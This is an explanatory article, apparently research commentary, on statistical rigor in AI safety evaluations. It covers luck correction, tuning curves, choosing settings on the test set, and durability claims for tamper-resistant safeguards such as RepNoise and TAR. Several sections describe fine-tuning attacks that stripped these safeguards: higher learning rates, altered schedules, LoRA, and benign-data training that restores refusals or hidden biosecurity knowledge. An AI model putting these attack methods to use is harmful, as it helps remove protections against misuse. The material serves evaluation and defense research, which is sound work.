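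To apply minP to a sweep, a team has to shuffle the results as if the safeguard did nothing. One way is to train the defended and undefended models with the same five seeds at each of nine configurations, which takes 90 training runs. For each seed, the team then randomly decides whether to swap the labels "defended" and "undefended", and makes the same swap at all nine configurations to preserve the correlation between them. Five seeds allow only 32 patterns of swaps, so the adjusted p-value can't go below about 0.03. A significant result would show only that the safeguard helps in at least one of the nine configurations.

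MinP corrects a p-value, but many safety papers report only a rate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) correct the score itself in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly draw random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, pick the winner on each subset, and measure how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the average excess to account for the size of the subsets and subtract it from the leader's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. A safety team that kept the answers from every configuration could make the same correction without any new training, although it would remove only luck in the test questions and not luck in the seed.

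### Tuning curves

Subtracting luck is one response to a search. Another is to show how the best result depends on the number of runs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the one the team actually used. Suppose a team has B results from randomly chosen configurations, sorted from worst (v₁) to best (v_B). The estimate for a smaller search of n runs is

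expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The term (i/B)ⁿ estimates the chance that all n runs score no better than vᵢ. Subtracting ((i−1)/B)ⁿ gives the chance that vᵢ is the best score. For the nine gaps in the invented grid, treated as random draws, the formula gives 16.8 points for one run and 26.7 for the best of three. A plot of these values against n is called a tuning curve, and it needs no extra training. The curve includes luck as well as real improvement, so it shows what a team would probably report after n runs, not what others would get by repeating its best run.

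The winner of a comparison can change with the number of tuning runs. When Dodge and colleagues tuned two text classifiers, logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to ten runs, and a neural network did with more. A paper that reported either result without the number of runs would have misled some readers.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula's estimates are too low on average. In the invented grid, the formula gives 34.5 points for n = 9, although the best of the nine gaps is 40. This is because the formula in effect draws nine results with replacement, and 35% of such samples miss the best one. Their unbiased version draws without replacement and gives 28.1 points for three runs and 40 for nine. They also tested the usual method of putting error bars on the curve, which is to resample the results. In their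 simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) that an unbiased estimate isn't necessarily better. The unbiased estimate varies more from sample to sample, and in their tests it more often identified the wrong model as the best. They still recommend the original formula.

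For small searches, the choice between the two formulas matters less than the lack of data. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared the same two networks using two different samples of 25 runs each. In one sample the more complex network eventually overtook the simpler one, and in the other it never did. The two formulas agreed within each sample, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The paper also derives confidence bands that contain the whole true curve with a stated probability, but these require a random search and many runs. For the model it examined, bounding the first k points of the curve at 80% confidence took about 6.25 × k runs, or about 56 for the best of nine, which is more than most safety teams can run for a large model.

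### Choosing on the test set

Machine learning researchers normally choose a configuration on a validation set and report its result on a separate test set, with both sets kept out of training. If they choose on the test set instead, the reported result includes any luck on those questions that helped the configuration win. A safety team does this whenever it chooses a learning rate by comparing harmful-answer rates on the same requests it uses for the reported result.

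The strongest evidence that the inflation can be small comes from Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on two image and three language benchmarks. For each of eight model types per benchmark, they ran 30 searches of 30 random configurations each. From each search, they picked the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy, then compared the test scores of the two.

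Choosing configurations on the test set instead of the validation set raised the average score in all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, but in 35 of them the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeats. The gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a large image benchmark, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language benchmark with about 500 test examples. When the team tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on a separate set of 2,000 new images, the advantage disappeared (86.12% for those chosen on the test set and 86.16% for those chosen on the validation set).

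When every model was tuned on the test set, only two of the 40 rankings changed, through swaps between near-equal neighbors, and the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Every model gained a similar amount, so the gains mostly canceled. When only one side of a comparison was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 rankings changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing test-tuned models with one another is reasonable if researchers disclose the tuning, but comparing them with validation-tuned models is unfair.

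Their searches picked configurations at random, without learning from earlier results, and they warn that a person who adjusts the settings after each run could produce larger gaps. *Winning by Peeking* describes a case of one-sided selection in which Orcetra chose on the test set, its two competitors didn't, and Orcetra won on 57% of 513 datasets. When Zhang and Zhao corrected the procedure on a sample of these datasets, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59% to 34%. But in a direct comparison, the selection rule accounted for only 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the rest to computing time, because Orcetra had routinely overrun its limit.

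Tuning can hurt results even when validation is done honestly. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that overfitting to validation scores was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the selected configuration did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

### Rankings and the tuning budget

A short search can also rank methods wrongly because it hasn't found good settings for all of them. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) examined this in offline policy learning, which trains agents on fixed records of behavior such as robot demonstrations. The study compared ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets, mostly with about 200 runs for each algorithm-dataset pair.

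On tasks with continuous movements, the best scores stopped improving much after 25 to 50 runs, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team that stopped tuning when its scores leveled off could therefore publish the wrong ranking. On Atari games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 runs, while scores kept rising. Tuning also reversed an established result. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL did worse than BCQ at settings based on the original papers, but did better after tuning.

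Omi and colleagues also compared variation across configurations with variation across seeds. Variation across configurations was larger in 92% of the pairings, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two were about equal. This fits the formula for real differences and luck. A broad sweep separates good settings from bad ones fairly reliably, but much of the order among the leaders may be chance. A team that runs many seeds at only one configuration misses the source of variation that is usually larger.

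### What carries over to safety measures

The formulas apply to harmful-answer rates as well as they do to accuracy, apart from the problem near zero. The reassuring result about rankings carries over less well, because it holds when every method gets the same tuning and the claim is only about which one is best. Many safety claims are about a level, such as "the model answers 7% of harmful requests", and a bias that shifts every method equally would make all of those numbers wrong without changing the ranking. Safety test sets of a few hundred requests are closer in size to RTE than to CIFAR-10, so the inflation is more likely to be one to three points than a tenth of a point.

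The image and language experiments also measured the quality that the training was meant to improve. Configurations that give good accuracy tend to have similar accuracy, so choosing among them changes the reported accuracy little, but they may differ in safety. For example, two learning rates could teach a model customer service equally well and leave it with very different harmful-answer rates. The evidence for small inflation therefore does not limit how much a team can improve a safety result by choosing a favorable configuration.

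Attacks are a special case because an attacker can keep the best model from many runs. Suppose someone fine-tunes an open-weight model forty times and one seed happens to remove far more of its refusals than the others. The result may not repeat, but the attacker still has the weights, so the damage is real. The score can still overstate that damage if the model happened to refuse unusually few of the particular test questions. To separate luck in the seed from luck in the test questions, researchers should test the saved model on new harmful requests as well as rerunning the attack.

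## Claims that a safeguard survives further fine-tuning

A durability claim covers every configuration and seed within its stated range, so a single run that brings back the harmful behavior refutes it. The claim is hard to support because a run that fails to bring the behavior back shows only that one configuration and seed failed. A configuration that makes the safeguard look durable is a very weak test, because an attacker has no reason to use it.

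Suppose a share f of the hyperparameter configurations in the range would break a safeguard, and its developers test n configurations drawn at random. The probability that they miss every successful attack is (1 − f)^n, which is 24% if f is 5% and n is 28. If 28 random tests produce no failures, the developers can conclude at 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of configurations break the safeguard, and an attacker needs just one that does. Developers also usually vary a few familiar settings rather than testing at random, so their 28 tests may provide much less evidence than 28 random ones.

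If an attack succeeds under one random seed in five, a developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, and one who runs it five times still has a 33% chance of never seeing it fail. An attacker who keeps trying new seeds needs five runs on average to succeed.

The range of settings a durability claim covers matters as much as the tests behind it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such claims with the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a break-in that takes an hour doesn't refute it. The paper also distinguishes attackers from ordinary users who might damage a safeguard by accident. A safeguard that holds in most runs could be quite useful against accidents but nearly useless against attackers.

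### How RepNoise and TAR work

Qi and colleagues re-tested two safeguards for open-weight models. They chose these two because the developers of both had clearly stated what kind of attacker the safeguards were meant to resist.

RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. This is meant to remove the information that an attacker's fine-tuning would build on. Rosati's team reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their main tests used learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5, and they warned that high learning rates can defeat the method.

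*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method meant mainly to hide knowledge that could help someone build weapons. TAR first scrambles the model's representations of, for example, texts about dangerous biology. It then repeatedly simulates short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusts the model's weights so that the model stays as uncertain as possible about those texts even after an attack.

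The TAR evaluation used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 24.0% before any attack and averaged 31.3% across 28 fine-tuning attacks. TAR also reduced accuracy on harmless subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

### Repeating the original attacks

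Qi and colleagues started with the developers' released models, code, data and settings. The RepNoise code always used the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. With that order fixed, they reproduced the published numbers. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack under five seeds.

The published numbers fell within the range of the five runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. Rosati's team had tested both rates, so their warning about high learning rates doesn't explain the failures.

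For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks under five seeds each. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. Again, the published numbers fell within the range of the repeats. But in the worst of its five runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. Picking the worst of five runs inflates the result somewhat, but luck in the test questions can't plausibly explain a rise from 25% to over 60%.

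The 45% result is 44% of the way from guessing to the undefended score. Whether this counts as a failure depends on a threshold, and developers who don't state one in advance can choose one after seeing the result.

Qi and colleagues next replaced both teams' training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, but kept the listed hyperparameters the same. The attacks became more consistent and generally more successful, and RepNoise now gave no more protection than the ordinary model had. The programs differed in small ways, such as which parts of each example counted toward the training error. Few papers list these details, so two teams can report the same configuration and still run different attacks.

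Finally, they made a small change to the learning-rate schedule of one attack on TAR, keeping the learning rate, step count, batch size and data the same. The original attack had worked in some runs and failed in others, but the modified attack largely recovered the hidden knowledge in every run. They concluded that TAR had resisted the original attack mainly by making its early training unstable.

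The researchers designed this schedule after studying how training on the TAR model went wrong. Choosing a configuration after seeing results would be a flaw in a comparison of two methods, but it is legitimate here because a real attacker would do the same and a counterexample is valid however it was found. Developers who want to support a durability claim can't select favorable configurations this way and have to search for the ones that undermine their claim.

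Other experiments suggest that neither safeguard had removed the knowledge. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. When they trained the TAR model on material its developers had wanted it to remember, it regained much of its biosecurity accuracy. Neither dataset contained the hidden information, so the models must still have held it.

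The settings of the test, like those of the attack, can change whether a safeguard is judged durable. An early TAR model scored above 45% without any further fine-tuning when the testers put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the model's full answers, instead of comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. A later release fixed this weakness but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

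These results refute the broad claims for both safeguards, but five seeds are too few to measure how often an attack would succeed across the whole range. Qi and colleagues also accept that such safeguards may raise an attacker's costs in some cases. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker pays for five runs instead of one, a real but small expense when each run is cheap.

### Selective reporting or selective emphasis

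Neither team's conduct fits the definition of selective reporting. Rosati's team ran a deterministic attack at each learning rate and disclosed a limit of the method. Nothing suggests that they ran other seeds and left out the results. They mistakenly treated one ordering of the data as representative of all orderings.

Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed even more, showing the result of every biosecurity attack in a color-coded chart and listing the settings of all 28 in an appendix. They wrote in the main text that TAR was not robust to two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, and called this a reason for more extensive testing. Yet they wrote in the abstract that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", with no exception for those attacks.

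This is selective emphasis, like putting a full grid in the appendix and only the best cell in the abstract. It does more damage to a durability claim because the best cell is still a true result at one setting, whereas reporting two attacks that removed a safeguard contradicts the claim that adversaries cannot remove it. LoRA is also a standard way to fine-tune with limited compute, so an attacker would probably try it early.

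The main results table had the same weakness, because it gave only the mean over the 28 attacks. As Qi and colleagues point out, 20 of the 28 were variations of one approach on one dataset, and only two used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the mean would be 28%, which looks like near-perfect protection. If half of the 28 were of the successful type, the mean would be 47.5% for the same safeguard. The mean depends on how many versions of each attack the developers include, whereas adding more versions of a failed attack does not change the worst case.

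A subtler problem is that Tamirisa's team improved TAR while looking at the attacks they would later use to judge it. When they found an attack that broke an early version, they added it to the list, which is good practice and made the test harder. They also added a short version of that attack to TAR's training. Mean accuracy after all 28 attacks then fell from 50.2% to 31.3%, and accuracy after the added attack fell from 63.9% to 24.7%.

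The improvement against that attack was real. But once developers have repaired a safeguard against a list of attacks, its score on that list is a poor guide to how it will handle other attacks, much as a test-set score is too favorable after tuning on that set. None of the 28 attacks used a learning rate above 4e-5, which was also the highest rate in TAR's own training. Holding back some attacks until the safeguard was final would have given a fairer test, and outside testers in effect do this.

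### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) made a much narrower claim when they published the paper at ICLR under the same title.

| | First version, August 2024 | ICLR version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps, with some of 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Biosecurity attacks | 28 | 26 |
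| Mean biosecurity accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Undefended model | 70.5% | 70.5% |

They also softened the last sentence of the abstract, which called tamper-resistance "a tractable problem" in 2024 and said in 2025 that progress on it was possible. In the 2025 version, they ran each attack under three seeds and acknowledged that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside those used in its training.

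The revision is probably the closest the TAR team came to a reply. They thanked Qi, Wei and three of their co-authors for useful discussions and cited the re-evaluation. Qi and colleagues, in turn, checked their re-implementations with the developers of both safeguards, tested a newer TAR model at its developers' request, and thanked Rosati and three members of the TAR team for feedback. The dispute led to a corrected claim, at least for TAR, without anyone alleging misconduct.

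Tamirisa and colleagues still wrote that accuracy stayed near random chance for nearly all attacks, but their own chart of the 26 biosecurity attacks is more mixed. Accuracy was 30% or lower after 18 of them, but above 40% after the other eight, and above 50% after six of those eight. The median is about 25%, the mean is 35% and the worst case is 68%. A durability claim should be judged by the worst case, and by that standard the safeguard failed, though a reader who saw only the median would think it perfect. Each figure is an average over three seeds, so accuracy in the worst single run may have been higher than 68%.

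In the same chart, LLMU, an older method for making a model forget, broke down under most of the 26 attacks and averaged 61.3% accuracy. Under two of them, however, its accuracy was only 27% and 30%, about the same as before any attack. If its developers had tested only one of those two configurations, they could have truthfully reported an almost perfect result.

TAR outperformed LLMU and the other older methods by at least 26 points on average. This supports the claim that TAR resists more attacks than its predecessors, which is useful but much weaker than the claim that attackers can't remove the safeguard.

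### A search for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench around the worst case. They tested 21 open-weight models, most of them with no special defense, against nine kinds of attack. Some attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data to imitate an accident, others used harmful data or other languages, and one altered the model's internal representations directly. With 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack, the full design has 7,560 trials.

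Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of them protected with TAR. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, with little loss of general ability. They used the weights released by the defenses' developers, so a poor re-implementation can't explain the failures. But their experiments measured refusal of harmful requests, so they don't directly re-test TAR's main claim about hidden weapons knowledge.

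This refutation is more convincing than the harmfulness scores alone would be, because an attacked model may lose no more than 10% of its original ability score. Without that limit, a search tends to find models that comply with every request but have become too incompetent to help anyone. The choice of limit affects the result, and Hossain and colleagues reported what happened under other values. When they relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two small Qwen models.

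To save computing time, they measured ability on 560 questions. For a model that scores 40%, the standard error is about 2 points, and the permitted drop is 4 points. Some of the selected models may therefore have lost more ability than the limit allows, since a search over 40 configurations favors those that scored well on the ability test by chance. The selected configuration's harmfulness score also partly reflects chance. Neither effect seems large enough to overturn a result that held for all 21 models.

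Hossain and colleagues also report each model's average score across the malicious attacks, using the best configuration for each attack. They treat this average as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker would need to do. This is a sensible use because two safeguards can both fail in the worst case while one fails under far fewer attacks, and that difference would matter to a developer choosing between them.

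A search of this kind can understate a defense's durability if the testers train the defense with poorly chosen settings. TAR has a setting that controls how much weight training gives to resistance. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues raised it from 1 to 4, and mean biosecurity accuracy after attack fell from 40.8% to 31.3%. Accuracy on harmless subjects also fell, from 62.5% to 54.9%. An outside team that trained its own TAR model at the lower value would have found a less durable safeguard than the method can produce.

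Developers can legitimately tune a defense's settings, because they fix them before releasing the model. TamperBench can search over the defense's settings as well as the attacker's. A fair test would find the defense's best settings, freeze the model, and only then search for attacks.

### The gap between claimed and tested step counts

Like TAR, other safeguards have withstood fewer fine-tuning steps in outside tests than their developers reported. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of this gap by Stephen Casper, one of their co-authors, and others. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but according to the review, the best safeguards withstood only several hundred when other teams tested them.

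Some gap of this kind would appear even if every developer were scrupulous. Let N be the fewest fine-tuning steps in which any configuration in the stated range breaks the safeguard. An outside team that succeeds in 300 steps has proved that N is at most 300. If a developer's attack fails after 5,000 steps, N could still be 300, because another configuration might succeed. Further testing can lower the best known upper bound on N but never raise it, so the several hundred steps in the review may also be too high.

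In the first TAR paper, the safeguard withstood 5,000-step attacks on one dataset but failed against 1,000-step parameter-efficient attacks on another. The 5,000-step figure was accurate for the attacks that produced it, but a claim covering both kinds of attack could cite at most 1,000 steps.

A step count is also hard to interpret without a learning rate, because under Adam 5,000 steps at 2e-6 can move a weight no further than 500 steps at 2e-5. By testing at a tenth of the learning rate, a developer could claim that a safeguard survives ten times as many steps without making it any harder to remove.

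## Claims that fine-tuning harms safety or that one method beats another

One successful attack refutes a durability claim. Many safety papers make claims about ordinary fine-tuning or competing methods, and what a single run can establish about those claims depends on their exact wording. Let h₀ be a model's harmful-answer rate before fine-tuning and h(c) its rate after fine-tuning with configuration c.

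- "Fine-tuning can harm safety" means that h(c) is higher than h₀ for at least one configuration that an ordinary user might choose. One configuration proves it, provided that the result holds under a few seeds.
- "Fine-tuning usually harms safety" means that h(c) is higher than h₀ in most of the runs that people actually carry out. To show this, researchers need a representative set of configurations, in which common settings count for more than rare ones.
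- "Method A beats method B" means that A has the lower rate after researchers have tuned both comparably. In symbols, h_A(c_A) < h_B(c_B), where equally thorough searches produced c_A and c_B.

Choosing which configuration to report by its result weakens the two kinds of claim in different ways. A team that tries twenty configurations and reports the most harmful one has still shown that fine-tuning can harm safety, but not that it usually does. When a team claims that its method beats another, the other method's configuration matters as much as its own.

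Readers easily mistake evidence that fine-tuning can harm safety for evidence that it usually does. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, with a harmful-answer rate of 16.1% after their Alpaca run. Their title, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, omits the "can", and a reader could take 16% as the normal result of fine-tuning.

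### How far better settings reduce the harm

Kim and colleagues challenged that reading. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly while varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of gradient accumulation steps. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights, which has nearly the same effect as using a larger batch. Models learn more slowly at low learning rates and large batch sizes, so the team trained those models for more epochs.

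At the default settings, the fine-tuned model answered 83 of the 520 harmful requests (15.96%) in a test set called AdvBench. The version that Kim and colleagues call "best tuned" answered 24 (4.62%). Its score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following marked from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so it was no less useful. With Alpaca as the training data, tuning cut the share of harmful requests answered from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

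Like the finding it qualifies, this result shows only what can happen, and one good configuration is enough to show that most of the harm from Dolly was avoidable. Kim and colleagues also claim more broadly that poor optimization choices, rather than an inherent trade-off, often cause the safety problems. That claim depends on how typical their default settings are. They used a learning rate of 2e-5 and 16 examples per step (8 on each of two processors). They describe these settings as those of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, but that team's Alpaca run used 128 examples per step. One epoch of Alpaca takes about 3,100 steps at 16 examples per step and 390 at 128. Some of the improvement from larger batches may therefore come from moving back toward the officially recommended batch size, at which the earlier team still measured 16.1%. The two teams scored answers differently, so the similar percentages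 don't mean much.

The criticism of selective reporting could also apply to Kim and colleagues. They don't say how they chose the "best tuned" model, list its exact settings, or mention using a separate set of harmful prompts to choose it. Their search plots show the harmful-answer rate and the MT-Bench score, so they probably chose the model using the same 520 harmful requests they used to report its results.

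Luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though. With 520 requests and a rate near 5%, the choice of requests contributes a standard deviation of about 1 point. Even if the seed contributed a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the most variable model that Fraser and colleagues trained, the best of nine equally good runs would beat the average by only about 6 points, compared with the observed gap of 11.

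Kim and colleagues also tested the Dolly models on other prompts, which they may not have used for tuning. These work as a partial check on the selection:

| Test | Llama-2 7B, default → tuned | Qwen2.5 3B, default → tuned | Phi-3 3B, default → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 16.0% → 4.6% | 63.5% → 13.3% | 49.0% → 18.3% |
| SafetyInstruct (harmful requests) | 8.6% → 5.0% | 30.6% → 6.2% | 14.9% → 2.0% |
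| RealToxicityPrompts (toxic continuations) | 5.7% → 6.4% | 6.8% → 3.5% | 9.4% → 5.7% |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 57.5% → 48.9% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 80.0% → 65.7% |
| Harmless prompts (higher is better) | 80.5% → 74.8% | 88.6% → 80.0% | 82.9% → 77.6% |

Tuning helped in 11 of the 12 harmful-prompt comparisons, so the effect is real and isn't confined to one model. But the famous fall from 16% to under 5%, a 71% relative improvement on AdvBench, is Llama's largest. On the other sets of harmful prompts, it improved by 42% and 15% or got slightly worse. The size of the improvement also depends on the scoring method. The 71% comes from matching refusal phrases. When GPT-4o graded the AdvBench answers from 1 (safest) to 5, the average fell from 1.59 to 1.34, which closes 43% of the gap to a perfect score.

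The last row of the table weakens the claim of equal usefulness. All three tuned models did worse on harmless prompts, by 5 to 9 points, even though the Llama model's MT-Bench score rose. Tuning also did not solve the problem for every model, since the tuned Phi model answered a larger share of AdvBench than the untuned Llama model.

Kim and colleagues also promote their own method, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. On Dolly it lowered the AdvBench rate to 2.70%, against 4.62% for ordinary fine-tuning with the best tuned settings, a difference of ten answers. They report one number for each method and no spread across seeds. They also appear to have chosen the strength of the averaging using the same prompts they report results on. The description of the experiments gives the strength as 0.1, but 2.70% matches the result for 0.25 in a comparison of three strengths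 on the same test. A strength of 0.01 gave 10.19%, and 0.4 gave 0% but cut the MT-Bench score to 3.29. The model from ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly was also more useful, scoring 4.89 on MT-Bench against 4.33 for the averaging method. The evidence that careful settings reduce harm is therefore much firmer than the evidence that the averaging method beats careful settings.

### Whether more epochs do more damage

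Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that the number of epochs makes little difference to the harmful-answer rate. Kim and colleagues reply that this holds when the learning rate is high, such as 5e-5. At that rate, the model leaves the region of safe weights early in training, so its harmful-answer rate is already high after the first epoch and stays high. When Kim and colleagues lowered the learning rate in the same experiment, the harmful-answer rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% and the model remained about as useful.

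The effect of one setting can depend on another. In the invented grid, going from 300 to 1,000 steps raises the undefended model's harm by 2 points at a learning rate of 1e-4, but by 23 points at 1e-5. A team that tested only the higher learning rate would truthfully report that training length hardly matters.

The reply is less certain as an explanation of the earlier result. The one-epoch Alpaca run of Qi, Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate of 2e-5, well below 5e-5. The direction of the change is also odd, because if harm simply grew with how far the weights move, longer training at a low learning rate should have produced more harmful answers, as it does in the invented grid. Kim and colleagues suggest that a low rate lets the model settle into a more stable region, where it is both safe and useful. That is possible, but they did not test it separately.

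Fraser and colleagues found a third pattern. When they trained at 2e-5 with LoRA, the harmful-answer rate either rose or stayed elevated over five epochs in all four of their combinations of model and dataset. Together, these studies don't support any general rule about the effect of more epochs. A paper that reports the effect of training length should give the learning rate in the same sentence.

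### What changes when the configuration stays the same

Fraser and colleagues kept the learning rate at 2e-5 and the batch size at 64, and varied things that most researchers would consider unimportant. They trained a small Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca of the same size. Using five seeds, five epochs and some additional datasets, they produced 150 saved models.

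In every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the original. This is very strong evidence that fine-tuning can harm safety, because one unlucky seed can't explain it. It also partly supports the claim that fine-tuning usually harms safety, but only at one learning rate, and Fraser and colleagues list the learning rate among the settings that still need study.

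The size of the harm varied much more than its direction. Besides the nine-point gap between seeds in the most extreme case, a single fine-tuned model could get noticeably different scores when the same test was repeated. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was 0.7. Repeated scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a test that is precise enough for an original model may be too noisy for its fine-tuned versions.

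This noise can reverse a conclusion. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped considerably. A team that trained only one model at each temperature could have found the opposite. A two-point gap between protective methods, such as the one between weight averaging and tuned fine-tuning on Dolly, is similarly hard to interpret from one run of each. Seeds probably matter less, though, when both rates are near zero.

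Fraser and colleagues also changed the training data without changing the configuration. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. Fine-tuning on these reduced safety far less. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch and ended up only slightly less safe than at the start. Since the training process was the same, the content or style of the original answers must account for most of the harm.

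The choice of dataset complicates any claim about what fine-tuning usually does. A set of runs can cover every common learning rate and still be unrepresentative if every run uses Dolly or Alpaca, two datasets that researchers know to be damaging. Kim and colleagues found that the same kind of training on ORCA did no measurable harm.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's interface, where one run on the Dolly dataset cost $37.95. The interface didn't reveal the training method, and the results followed a very different trend from those of the open models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after fine-tuning. Results from open models may therefore be weak evidence of how fine-tuning affects the safety of commercial models.

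Fine-tuning on common instruction datasets at common settings seems to weaken the refusals of small open models more often than not. How much it weakens them depends on the settings, the data and the model, so no single percentage describes the effect.

### Two datasets under sixteen configurations

To weight configurations by how often people use them, researchers need to know which ones people use. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) collects the settings from papers that had trained the same models on 1,000 general instructions. It covers how well models follow instructions rather than how safe they are, but the training is of the same kind.

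They found no shared standard. Ten papers had trained Llama-2-7B this way, with learning rates from 1e-5 to 5e-5, batch sizes from 8 to 128 and between 3 and 15 epochs. Seven of the ten used three epochs. Settings differed widely even among papers that used the same data, a hand-picked collection called LIMA. Two of these papers trained for three epochs, but one used a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 32 (about 94 steps), while the other used 2e-5 and 128 (about 23 steps). The product of learning rate and step count, a rough measure of how much the weights can change, is about ten times as large in the first paper. For Mistral 7B, the learning rates alone differed by a factor of 25.

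Moon and colleagues then tested whether such differences could change a published conclusion. An earlier team had reported that Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 longest entries in Alpaca, produces better models than LIMA. Moon and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset under 16 configurations, covering every combination of two learning rates, two schedules, two batch sizes and two numbers of epochs (3 and 15). GPT-4o compared the answers of each pair of models on three sets of test questions, with the answers in random order.

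If Moon and colleagues had reported only one configuration, they could have shown that Alpaca-Longest was better than LIMA by choosing any of at least five, or that LIMA was better by choosing any of at least two others. They conclude that arbitrary hyperparameters can support arbitrary conclusions.

Their own figures suggest a milder conclusion. They also compared each configuration with a reference configuration, Setting 1, on the same dataset and 180 test questions. The two configurations where LIMA did better, Settings 8 and 16, produced poor models. The Setting 16 model lost to the Setting 1 model by 109 to 61 when trained on LIMA and by 145 to 30 when trained on Alpaca-Longest. LIMA did better at Setting 16 at least partly because that configuration harmed the Alpaca-Longest model more. Some of the configurations where Alpaca-Longest did better also produced poor models. At Setting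 12, the LIMA and Alpaca-Longest models each lost to their Setting 1 versions by about 145 to 26.

The best models came from a learning rate of 2e-5, a batch size of 256 and 15 epochs. Moon and colleagues say Alpaca-Longest is arguably the better dataset at these settings, as the earlier team had reported. The ranking reversed when they varied the settings freely, but tuning them for both datasets restored it.

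But poor configurations are common. Three epochs, the most popular choice in the survey, gave clearly worse results than fifteen. A team that copied its settings from the literature would probably compare two undertrained models without knowing it.

Testing a second model doesn't solve this. Moon and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and again found that the better dataset depended on the configuration. The best settings also changed with the model, so a configuration tuned on one model may be a poor choice for another. On Alpaca-Longest, Setting 11 beat Setting 1 by 129 to 45 with Mistral but lost to it by 96 to 75 with Llama.

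One of the best configurations beat Setting 1 on LIMA by 89 to 83. With 180 questions, a margin that small could easily be due to chance, and Moon and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds. The margins of 145 to 30 are far too large to be due to chance.

As a remedy, they propose tuning each dataset within a stated pool of configurations and comparing the best results. The GPT-4o fees for comparing all the Llama configurations on one set of questions came to only $11.25, so the main expense is training. In safety research, if a team picks the configuration with the fewest harmful answers for each method, it compares best cases on the same measure it reports. This is one reason to choose configurations by general capability instead.

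### Conflicting evidence on learning rates

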